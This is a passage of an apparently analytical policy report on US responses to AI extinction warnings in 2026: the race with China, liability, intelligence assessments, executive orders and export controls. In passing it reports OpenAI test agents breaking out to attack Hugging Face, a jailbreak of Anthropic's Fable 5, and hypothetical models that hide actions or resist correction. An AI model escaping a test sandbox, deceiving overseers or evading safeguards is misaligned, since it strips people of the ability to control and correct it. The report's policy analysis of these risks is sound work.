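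Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, gives another reason for speed. She thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because governments cannot tell how close their rivals are to it and may miscalculate. She therefore thinks a faster and more open race could be safer than a slow and secretive one. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, but a government that expects a decisive advantage from AGI has strong reasons to hide its progress.

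The administration does not seem to base its policy on recursive self-improvement. Dean Ball, who helped write the Action Plan, told TIME in 2025 that most people in the administration thought the idea overblown and unlikely, though views may have changed since. That view makes the race framing harder to justify, because without very rapid self-improvement, coming second in AI would be damaging but probably recoverable. Very rapid self-improvement would make the lead matter much more, but it would also make the warnings about losing control more important. An official who expects a short lead to become permanent should therefore take those warnings more seriously than one who does not.

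### How far ahead is the United States?

Trump told CNBC in July 2026 that the United States was "substantially number one" in AI, according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). Later that month he said it led China "by a lot". He did not say how he measured the lead. More careful estimates vary widely, mostly because they measure different things.

Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the same commission that had proposed the Manhattan Project, compares what the two countries put into AI with what they get out of it:

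| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI capital spending, 2025 | at least $350 billion (Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google) | under $40 billion (major cloud companies) |
| Computing used to train a top model, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ operations (xAI's Grok 4) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations (Alibaba's Qwen3-Max) |
| Score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, January 2026 | 47 (OpenAI's GPT-5.2) | 47 (Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5) |
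| Price per million tokens (words or parts of words) | $4.81 | $1.20 |

The American companies spent about nine times as much, and the American model used about 33 times as much computing power. Yet two leading models, one from each country, had the same score, and the Chinese one cost a quarter as much to use. The spending figures are uncertain, since Bank of America estimated Chinese spending at $98 billion, which would mean the American companies spent less than four times as much. The tie also covers only those two models, and Luong judges that the best American models were still slightly ahead overall.

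A large advantage in computing power can produce only a small advantage in benchmark scores because each further improvement needs much more computing than the last. Chinese developers have also had to use computing power sparingly. Kimi K2, for instance, has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. A benchmark measures how well a model does certain tasks, many of which small models can learn to do well. The developers themselves reported some of the Chinese results that Luong describes.

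Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, has put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. How much time that gap represents depends on how fast scores are rising. It amounts to less than three months if the best score rises by 1% a month, but more than a year if it rises by 0.2% a month. One person could therefore think America is a year ahead while another, looking at the same two models, thinks the gap has almost closed.

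Epoch AI, a research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute avoid this problem by estimating how many months the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones. This lag is a useful measure of how soon a dangerous capability will spread, but only a rough measure of China's position. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, but Meta has done so too, and a Chinese company could keep its best model private. The comparison also leaves out models that American companies have built but not yet released.

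If AI takes over AI research, chips may matter more than any of these scores, because a country with more chips could run more artificial researchers and more experiments. The 2024 commission report said that the United States and its partners had the advantage in advanced chips and that the United States led in total computing power, but it warned that Chinese users could rent some of that power through the cloud. The chip advantage is also vulnerable. Schmidt and Work pointed out in 2021 that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips.

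The race also looks different if it is about adoption. Luong counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, the largest such group on the site. She warns that the United States could lose the worldwide market and its influence over technical standards even if it keeps the better models. Chinese factories that use cheap open models also produce industrial data that American companies may find hard to obtain, and chip controls do little to prevent that.

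Some who want America to win the race think China is weaker than it looks. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, told a House committee that China was a "fast-following adversary" whose "ambitions outstrip its abilities" in capital, talent and chips. Mahmood (2026) argues that China increasingly steals American technology because of this weakness. If so, better security at American laboratories might protect America's lead better than faster development, which would also give thieves better models to steal.

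Congress lacks a reliable measure of the US lead over China. In August 2026 Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced the *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), which would require an official assessment of China's AI power within 180 days. So far, people's estimates of the lead have had little effect on their conclusions about regulation. Lehane argued that a narrow lead was a reason to regulate less, while Trump, who thinks the lead is wide, told CNBC that the country needed some guardrails but should do "as little as possible".

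### Is China racing for superintelligence?

The Manhattan Project proposal makes most sense if China is trying to build AGI first. The commission's own key findings offer little evidence that it is. They list Chinese work on autonomous vehicles and weapons, data processing, military decision-making and "cognitive warfare", and describe government-led efforts to build advanced models, but do not identify a Chinese programme to build AGI.

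Luong describes Chinese policy as putting widespread use of AI first. The 2017 national plan called for AI in manufacturing, health care, transport, public administration and the armed forces. With the "AI+ Initiative" in August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, made adoption the organising principle of its AI policy. Luong thinks China's approach assumes that a country wins through constant use and improvement rather than "a single breakthrough model". This approach suits a country with a huge manufacturing sector, slowing growth and an ageing population.

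Translation has added to the confusion. English versions of Chinese documents often use "artificial general intelligence" for a term that Luong translates as "general AI". In Chinese policy, the term means broadly capable AI that companies can adapt to particular industries, not necessarily AI that matches or surpasses the human mind. Readers who don't know this could mistake a document about factory productivity for evidence of a race to AGI.

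Some evidence supports the other reading. China's leaders want the country to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its laboratories are building models that can reason, write software and carry out long tasks, the abilities that automated AI research would need. In 2025 a DeepSeek model reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Chinese state has also run crash programmes before, such as Project 596, which led to an atomic bomb test in 1964. Kuiken argued that Washington should assume that China could surprise it at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China had pulled ahead.

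His advice is a reasonable precaution, since missing a secret programme could have very serious consequences. But it would apply whatever the evidence showed, so it cannot help anyone decide whether such a programme exists.

Export controls make it hard to tell whether China's training runs are smaller because its leaders do not care much about superintelligence or because they cannot get enough chips. Luong leaves that question open. Publishing model weights is an odd choice for a government that hopes for a decisive secret advantage, but it makes sense for companies that are behind and want outside developers to help them catch up. A better test would be how China uses new chips as its supply improves. Putting most of them into a few enormous training runs and no longer publishing the results would suggest a race for superintelligence, while spreading them among factories, hospitals and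 cloud customers would suggest the opposite.

For now, the public evidence suggests that the Chinese government's main goal is the adoption of AI, though some Chinese companies are also trying to reach the frontier. American policy could change the government's goal. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. If the United States declared a sprint for a decisive advantage, it could persuade Beijing to begin the programme that the United States was trying to beat.

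### Mark Beall's two races

In June 2025 Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who had worked on AI policy, told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the United States was in two races. The first is with China for commercial, military and political advantage, and he wants America to win it. The second is the race towards superintelligence, in which he sees humanity as competing against time and its own creation. He said humanity cannot win this second race and can at best survive it.

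He proposes different policies for the two races. For the first, he wants to stop Chinese military researchers from buying or stealing American technology, remove the bureaucratic barriers that keep AI from soldiers and intelligence officers, and get American systems to allies before they have to choose Chinese ones. For the second, he wants a narrow dialogue with Beijing, and perhaps a treaty if the two countries can find a way to verify compliance. He compared this with how the superpowers stepped back during the Cuban missile crisis.

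Beall's framing is valuable because it does not require anyone to trust China or give up military competition. American and Soviet leaders negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while competing in nearly everything else. Beall also addresses the question that Kuiken avoided, by treating control of the system as a separate problem from who owns it. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), by the centre's director, Thomas Greminger, takes a similar view. It criticises Trump's remark about winning and argues that rivals can cooperate out of self-preservation. Beall's version is probably more persuasive in Washington because he accepts most of the hawks' case against Beijing.

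His evidence for the second race was weak, however. He cited warnings from Nobel laureates and said that the designers of advanced AI were buying bunkers, which shows that they are afraid but not that AI is dangerous. He also treated misuse and loss of control as one risk when he described superintelligence as a threat "in the wrong hands or without guardrails". A treaty might address loss of control, but wanting to keep the technology out of the wrong hands could give each country another reason to build it first.

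The two races are also hard to separate. The same companies, chips and models serve both, and a coding agent that helps the Pentagon repair its software can help a laboratory design the next model. If Congress followed Beall's advice to deregulate and accelerate in the first race, it would probably speed up the second. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that arms control faces a similar problem because military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. Beall's plan would need a line between AI that the country should build as fast as possible and AI that it should not build without an agreement, and he did not tell the committee where to draw it.

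## Do US leaders and intelligence agencies treat the warnings as relevant to strategy?

Officials who hear that AI could kill everyone might dismiss the danger, expect ordinary law to manage it, consider it smaller than the danger of losing to China, or treat it as a strategic threat in itself, as they treat nuclear war. Only the last view gives the security agencies a strong reason to work on loss of control. Donald Trump and his senior officials have mostly taken the first three positions, and some have taken two different positions within a week.

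### Trump and Vance: a hoax or a Trojan horse

On 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his warning, a reporter asked Trump whether he was concerned about AI leading to human extinction. *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (Mason, 2026) reports that he replied, "No, I don't have any." He worried that the country would be in "a very bad position" if it failed to win, and estimated that it led China by about a year. Soon afterwards, in Ireland, he said that "very negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen", as LBC's *Trump dismisses call for AI slow-down* reports. On 14 September he wrote on Truth Social that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he compared it to the investigation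 into his campaign's ties with Russia and to his impeachment over Ukraine.

Trump did not say which step of the extinction argument he thinks fails. The closest he came to giving a reason was his claim that a "SICK conspiracy" was working against AI, but a motive to lie would not show that the warnings are false. His account also makes it hard to explain why AI companies would give such warnings. He himself asked why they would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". That question counts against the hoax theory, since people who invent a danger for profit would not normally ask for rules that ruin them.

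Vice President JD Vance suggested a different motive on the same day. He told reporters he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", and said it looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* takes him to mean that large companies hope for terms that disadvantage their competitors. This is more plausible than Trump's version, since costly rules tend to favour rich companies. But the same rules are unlikely both to bankrupt the leading companies and to entrench them. Vance's suspicion also isn't evidence against the danger itself, since an airline could lobby for costly safety inspections to hurt a cheaper rival even though plane crashes are a real risk.

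Trump does not always describe AI as harmless. In the same series of posts, he claimed that his administration had stopped "AI 'people'", including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, from doing bad or potentially bad things. He also said that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In another September post, which The Indian Express quotes, he promised not to "in any way hinder or stifle" the industry but to "watch over it, as it grows". So he accepts that somebody may have to stop a company, and he offers his own judgement as the safeguard.

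That safeguard works only if the president hears about a problem in time and has the power to act. OpenAI's researchers did not know at the time that their agents were breaking into Hugging Face, so the White House could hardly have known either. The president also has no general legal power to block the release of a model. The safeguard also depends on a president who will leave office, while a rule or an inspection body can remain in place.

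Vance had sounded more cautious in May, when he warned Air Force Academy graduates not to "submit" to AI (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). He was talking about officers who let a machine make their decisions. His advice is useful to officers who can still choose whether to do that, but the researchers fear a system that takes the choice away.

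### Can liability and voluntary restraint manage the danger?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warnings but also described how to deal with AI's risks. At a defence conference on 10 September, he said it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that he thought fear of data centres and fear of change had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". He may be right about many of the people who shared Coxon's post, since few of them have probably read a paper on alignment, but he is less convincing about Evan Hubinger or Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment long before data centres became an election issue.

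Michael said that the free market, collaboration within the industry and engagement with the government could mitigate the harms. BOL News reports that on 16 September he explained why he would not go further, contrasting Europe's approach of regulating technology in advance with letting companies develop products and enforcing existing laws when something goes wrong. He pointed to rules that the Federal Trade Commission already oversees. He called the Hugging Face break-in concerning but said, "I don't know what kind of regulation would stop that from happening." He also worried about a few AI executives holding too much power and about frightened officials making decisions that would benefit established companies.

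There is a good case for this view. Officials who write detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months will probably forbid some harmless things and miss some dangerous ones. A court judges after the event, when it knows what happened. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to find the cheapest effective precautions, and it knows its own systems better than any regulator. Liability has worked tolerably well for cars and power tools.

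But liability gives a company the right incentive only if the company expects to pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would do $20 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $200 billion. But the developer is what lawyers call judgment-proof. It can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. Spending $50 billion to remove the risk would therefore cost its shareholders more than it saved them, even though it would prevent $200 billion of expected harm.

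Legal liability gives companies no incentive to avoid causing extinction. No plaintiffs, courts or company would remain, so the expected legal cost is zero however likely extinction is. Executives have a separate reason for care because they would die too, but this motive is weak because they collect an unusually large share of the gains from winning, while their own lives are a tiny share of what they put at risk. Some of them also believe that a less careful rival would build the same system anyway.

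Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when an AI system causes a small accident, courts should also charge its developer for the larger accidents it risked. If AI agents broke into a company's servers, ordinary damages would cover the repairs. Weil would add punitive damages in proportion to the much worse harm that the same failure could have caused, and would require developers to carry insurance. Developers would then pay for the risk of catastrophe in advance, which would partly fix the problem that nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

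Weil's scheme requires a court to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which experts have been unable to agree on. It also depends on small accidents happening first. An AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction would lead to no lawsuits beforehand. In any case, Michael was defending enforcing existing law, and American courts do not normally calculate damages as Weil proposes.

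Michael's own example fits his argument poorly. Product liability covers products that a company sells, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test. Hugging Face could perhaps sue for negligence, but it wasn't buying the agents, so it had no way to demand safer ones through the market. Michael is right that a rule could not simply have forbidden the attack, since OpenAI already intended to isolate the agents. A rule might have required staff to watch such tests live, or outside experts to check the isolation first. Either could have shortened the attack, though it might not have prevented it.

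Michael also suggested that companies could voluntarily pause some work while they try to understand the risks better. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until earlier in 2026 and now co-chairs his council on science and technology, supports this idea more strongly. KUNR reports that Sacks has backed the company heads' warnings and the idea of a slowdown, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He therefore takes the danger more seriously than Trump does, but sees no need for the government to impose anything.

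Jack Clark of Anthropic answered that there was "a collective action problem". A company that slows down alone bears all the losses while its rivals carry on, so the danger to the world may hardly change. In NPR's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026), Clark said that Anthropic had slowed down several times, but did not say what it had slowed, when or for how long. Sacks has a fair point about sincerity, since a company that fears one of its own unreleased models can stop work on it at once, but Clark is right about the industry as a whole. Companies that slowed down together might need official permission after all, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output.

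### The danger of coming second

After Amodei called for a slowdown, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told Politico that winning and staying ahead in AI was probably among the most important things the United States had to do, for both military and economic reasons. He called it a race the country could not lose, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava.

Taken literally, the claim that a country cannot lose a race implies that it should accept any risk to win. The Air Force does not reason this way about anything else. It wants a new bomber before China has one, but it still tests the bomber before giving it to crews. Meink presumably meant that losing the race would be very harmful, in which case he would have to compare that harm with the harm of losing control of AI. He did not make that comparison in the remarks Népszava quotes.

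Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, made a related objection, saying that a runaway AI system that hacks websites and damages other systems threatens the Pentagon as much as any other organisation. He added that the Pentagon can be very good at assessing risks but had so far avoided assessing this one. His argument uses the Pentagon's own standard, since armed forces that depend on software have a military reason to care whether they can control it, even if they have no opinion about extinction.

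Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has talked about AI's dangers more than any other senior official. In September he told CNBC that AI was a "national security issue". He rejected a pause because other countries would keep developing the technology, adding, "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy." In October, after the first meeting of the White House task force he leads, he named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries with significant technical capability and said, "We need to stay ahead of them" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*).

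Clayton argues that AI "amplifies" existing cyber risks to water, electricity, communications and defence. A country with inferior AI would have to protect these sectors against attackers with better tools, so the United States must keep its AI at the cutting edge while it hardens its networks. He also cited the arrest of a Saudi software engineer at OpenAI, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in a company meeting room. Clayton said the case showed "the lengths that people will go to try and supplant our leadership". Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* notes that he did not call the case state-sponsored.

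This argument is sound when applied to hostile hackers, because a defender with the better model can find and repair weaknesses before an attacker finds them. Some of that work would also help against runaway agents, since a well-protected server resists an intruder whether or not a person sent it. Clayton also said that the United States had to "lead and lead responsibly".

But every danger in these remarks comes from people who misuse AI or steal it. They don't address a system that its own American developer can't control, and being ahead wouldn't protect against that. His case against a pause also holds only against an American halt that nobody else joins, which is close to what some campaigners want. Amodei had proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, common standards among democratic countries and eventually cooperation with rivals. Clark wants to keep the lead over China by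 restricting chip exports. An official could share all of Clayton's worries about China and still support those measures.

Clayton's statement that the president wants the country to "stay the leaders in superintelligence" is harder to interpret. Under the new official vocabulary, it could mean racing to build systems far beyond human ability or merely having a strong software industry. The danger of losing control is very different in the two cases.

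### Officials who see a threat in itself

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI treated loss of control as a security risk, though it did not use that term. The order gave three examples of what could make a model a serious risk to security: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

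Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told Axios shortly before he left office in January 2025 that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe, and whether America or China prevailed. Sullivan had earlier made it American policy to keep as large a lead as possible in key technologies, and he never proposed giving up that goal. Because he and his colleagues took the warnings seriously, they added testing and reporting while continuing to compete with China.

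Some members of Congress have gone further. At the House hearing in June 2025 where Mark Beall described his two races, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, said that nobody should release AI, American or Chinese, "until we know it's safe". Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could create an independent actor the whole world would have to contend with. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that anyone who felt no urgency was "not paying attention". The hearing was still mainly about beating China, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, but in its excerpts members of both parties treated loss of control as a security problem more than a year before Coxon's post. In September 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, also urged Washington to take the threat seriously, according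 to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026).

Officials also have a diplomatic reason to discuss the danger. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that China had refused to engage on nuclear arms control and missile defence but appeared "more interested in the case of AI". He thought Chinese officials saw a gap in capability that favoured the United States. The United States would have more to bargain with while it leads. China may, as a hawk could argue, only want to limit a competition it is losing, but countries often negotiate because they are behind. The newspaper noted in August that Trump had neither explained his aims for such talks nor expressed any concern about AI.

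### Loss of control in the formal assessments

The US intelligence agencies' *Annual Threat Assessment* is a better guide to what the government has studied than remarks to reporters. It shows the public and Congress which dangers the agencies rank highest. The 2025 edition, published two months after Trump returned to office, discusses AI mainly in its pages on China. The agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. They also expected the Chinese armed forces to use large language models for deception, fake news and attacks on networks.

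The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment does not mention loss of control of AI. The agencies organized it by hostile actor, starting with drug traffickers, terrorists and other criminals, followed by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The earlier 2024 edition, published under Biden, also had a section on disruptive technology, which warned that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than companies and governments could prevent dangerous outcomes. That warning was vague and did not mention AI escaping human control, but it did describe a danger that required no hostile actor. The agencies may have secret studies of loss of control. The public document shows only that they did not rank it among the threats most worth telling Congress about.

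Outside contractors have looked at the question more directly. In November 2022 the State Department commissioned a report from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI, for $250,000. The company published the report, *Defense in Depth*, in March 2024. One of its three authors was Mark Beall, who later testified about the two races. The three spoke to more than 200 people, including officials, security experts and employees of leading AI companies.

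Gladstone gave equal weight to loss of control and the use of AI as a weapon. It wrote that advanced systems "may be uncontrollable if they are developed using current techniques", and that the worst case was a threat of extinction. It also argued that competition between developers made both dangers worse. It recommended that Congress create an AI agency and make it illegal to train models above a certain amount of computing power. Developers would need permission to train somewhat smaller models, and publishing the weights of powerful ones could become a crime.

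Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the limit on training, and he was right. Apart from this political problem, the evidence has weaknesses. Gladstone's 200 interviews reveal what insiders believe, including things they would not say publicly, but Gladstone chose the interviewees, so their views may not be representative. Gladstone also asked some employees of AI companies for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Gladstone called these figures informal and probably biased. No such incident occurred that year, which is consistent with even the 20% estimate but gives no reason to trust the higher figures.

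The report is the most alarming document the government has paid for on this subject, but the State Department said it did not represent the government's views. It is evidence that somebody in the department thought the question was worth asking in 2022, not that the department accepted the report's conclusions.

In the NDAA for fiscal 2023, Congress ordered a broader study, telling the Department of Homeland Security to assess risks that could set back or end civilisation. RAND's resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. It devotes much of its attention to how AI could make other catastrophes more likely, for instance by helping someone engineer a disease. It also considers the possibility that AI systems would disempower people, which is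 close to the permanent loss of control that researchers fear.

RAND's method suits the subject better than Gladstone's in one respect, because RAND did not begin by looking for an enemy. It compared AI with hazards that have no intentions, such as asteroids and volcanoes. The comparison also shows how little anyone knows about AI. Astronomers can count large asteroids and calculate their orbits, and geologists can date past eruptions, but RAND had no comparable record for estimating how often AI systems disempower people. An official ranking the six dangers would have the least evidence about AI, which is changing fastest.

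Clayton's task force has asked the council that Sacks co-chairs for another assessment of AI's risks, to be done with the help of experts who include Nobel laureates. If Geoffrey Hinton is one of them, the study will probably address extinction, which he has warned about.

### Why the agencies might overlook it

No intelligence agency has publicly said why its assessments omit loss of control, so the following explanation is an inference. Analysts usually judge a threat by asking who could do harm and whether they want to. That works well for a Chinese missile programme, but a misaligned AI system has no obvious place in it, because the system might have no owner who wants the harm and would most likely appear at an American company. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* quotes Clayton's formal task as making "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", and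 "enabled" implies that somebody is using the AI.

Executive Order 12333, which governs the intelligence agencies, also counts most American companies as "United States persons" and restricts what the agencies may collect about them. There are good reasons for these restrictions, since Americans generally do not want the agencies spying on their businesses. But as a result, the agencies can investigate a laboratory in Hangzhou more freely than one in San Francisco, where many of the most advanced models are developed.

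This can't be the full explanation. Until 2024 the annual assessments discussed pandemics and climate change, which can threaten the country without an enemy. The agencies dropped such topics when the administration changed, so political priorities must also matter. The legal restrictions also allow plenty of relevant work. Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of its own AI systems, which is an ordinary question for foreign intelligence. American analysts could study how well Chinese laboratories isolate their AI agents, or what Beijing would do if some escaped, without collecting anything about an American company.

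China's spy chief seems to view AI much as his US counterpart does, as a threat in the other country's hands. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that AI endangered China's national security. According to Geo News, he warned that foreign powers could use it to threaten social order, and named American models from Anthropic and OpenAI because of their hacking abilities.

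## What has the executive branch required of AI developers?

Since 2023 two presidents have issued many orders, memoranda and agreements on frontier AI, but only two of these measures have put a binding duty on developers because of what their models might do. President Biden made companies report on their largest training runs, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner used two of its models. The other measures bind federal agencies or government contractors, or make requests that companies may refuse.

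### What survives of Biden's rules

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, mostly gave instructions to federal agencies, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI policies. The main exception applied to companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, about a fifth of what xAI later used for Grok 4. They had to tell the Commerce Department what they were training, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and how the model had performed in any tests for dangerous abilities.

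The order did not require anyone to run such tests, and it gave no official the power to stop a training run or a release. Because it relied on the Defense Production Act, wilful refusal to report was a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine was trivial for a company of this size, though the risk of prison probably was not. Commerce had few ways to check the reports. Still, companies had to report during training, when a company may be the only one to know that a dangerous model exists. No federal rule has required this kind of reporting since Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

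Biden's order also called for a national security memorandum on AI, which he issued in October 2024. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* describes it as nearly 40 pages long and wide-ranging. The memorandum, too, was mainly for agencies. It made the AI Safety Institute, a new body within the Commerce Department, the main contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models, but testing was voluntary.

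Trump kept this memorandum for more than a year after revoking the order, then replaced it on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). An accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), says Biden's version burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. The testing body, which the administration renamed CAISI in 2025, still exists even though the order and Biden's memorandum are no longer in force.

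### Testing before release

Trump issued his own order on testing frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, uses secret benchmarks to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure and could use the model to find holes in their own defences. The government helps choose those partners.

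Officials argued for weeks over how much to require of developers. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft that the White House rejected in May allowed up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* calls the testing in that draft mandatory. This seems mistaken, because Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* finds that both the draft and the signed order rule out compulsory licensing. Some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines.

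Developers face no penalty for refusing to take part. The benchmark shows whether a model is good enough at hacking for the government to want early access, but the order doesn't define a level of danger at which the developer must hold the model back. Officials can tell a company what they found and ask it to delay release.

CAISI has a smaller role than its purpose would suggest. The order gives the main jobs to the NSA, the Treasury and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and does not name CAISI. Commerce advises through CAISI's parent standards institute, and BGR reports that even this role was missing from the May draft. The NSA is a sensible choice for judging hacking, since few organisations know more about it, but secret benchmarks make it hard for outside researchers to check whether the threshold is right.

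The order's trigger, a threshold for hacking ability, covers only part of what the extinction warnings are about. A model could be excellent at deceiving its supervisors or automating AI research and still fall below it. The same models will probably be good at all of these, so a hacking test may still identify the models of concern, even though it doesn't measure the other abilities. A bigger weakness is that the 30 days come shortly before a model leaves the company. By then the company may already have used it for months to write code and run experiments, which is when recursive self-improvement would begin.

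Lawyers nevertheless take the order seriously. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "voluntary in form" but describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that developers consider building the government's 30 days into their release schedules, and says the framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

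The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Federal hacking law mostly punishes people who intend to gain access, so it applies much more readily to a criminal using an AI agent than to a developer whose agents escaped from a test.

### Conditions for government suppliers

Companies that sell AI to the security agencies face stricter terms under the memorandum of 5 June. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no supplier can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the armed forces depend on. As far as the law allows, agency heads must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions lasting up to a year.

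These terms followed a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by putting the company on a supply chain blacklist, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* notes that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the blacklist, and that the memorandum allows for a waiver.

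The memorandum also requires that AI systems in the security agencies be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which is roughly the ability people would no longer have after a loss of control. It makes research into controllability a priority, if Congress provides the money. The controllability requirement is a good rule, but it applies only to systems that the government uses.

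The ban on unapproved changes could delay fixing a dangerous model. If a developer discovered that a model already running on a military network had learned to hide its actions, the developer would probably understand the fault before the government did, but would need official approval to withdraw or repair the model. Approval might take only minutes, and the government has a fair reason for the ban, since no army wants a supplier to be able to switch off its software during a war.

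The privacy group EPIC also objects to the memorandum, arguing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and gives agencies little guidance on how to protect them.

### The export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. The two are versions of one model. Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public earlier that week, has safeguards against uses such as hacking. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and went to far fewer users. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company gave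 foreigners access without a licence. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Lutnick did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the technique involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argues that every developer's safeguards have narrow holes like this, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But it had also spent weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the US government and others, so it is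 odd that the government acted only after the public had the model.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) repeats public reports that a US company told senior officials that researchers had got past the model's safeguards and could use it to find unknown vulnerabilities and write programs to exploit them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, would not tell Congress whether the warning had come from Amazon's chief executive, as the Wall Street Journal had reported. S&P Global quotes him as saying that the action "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. CAISI cannot block a model itself, but another part of the Commerce Department can apparently use its findings to do so.

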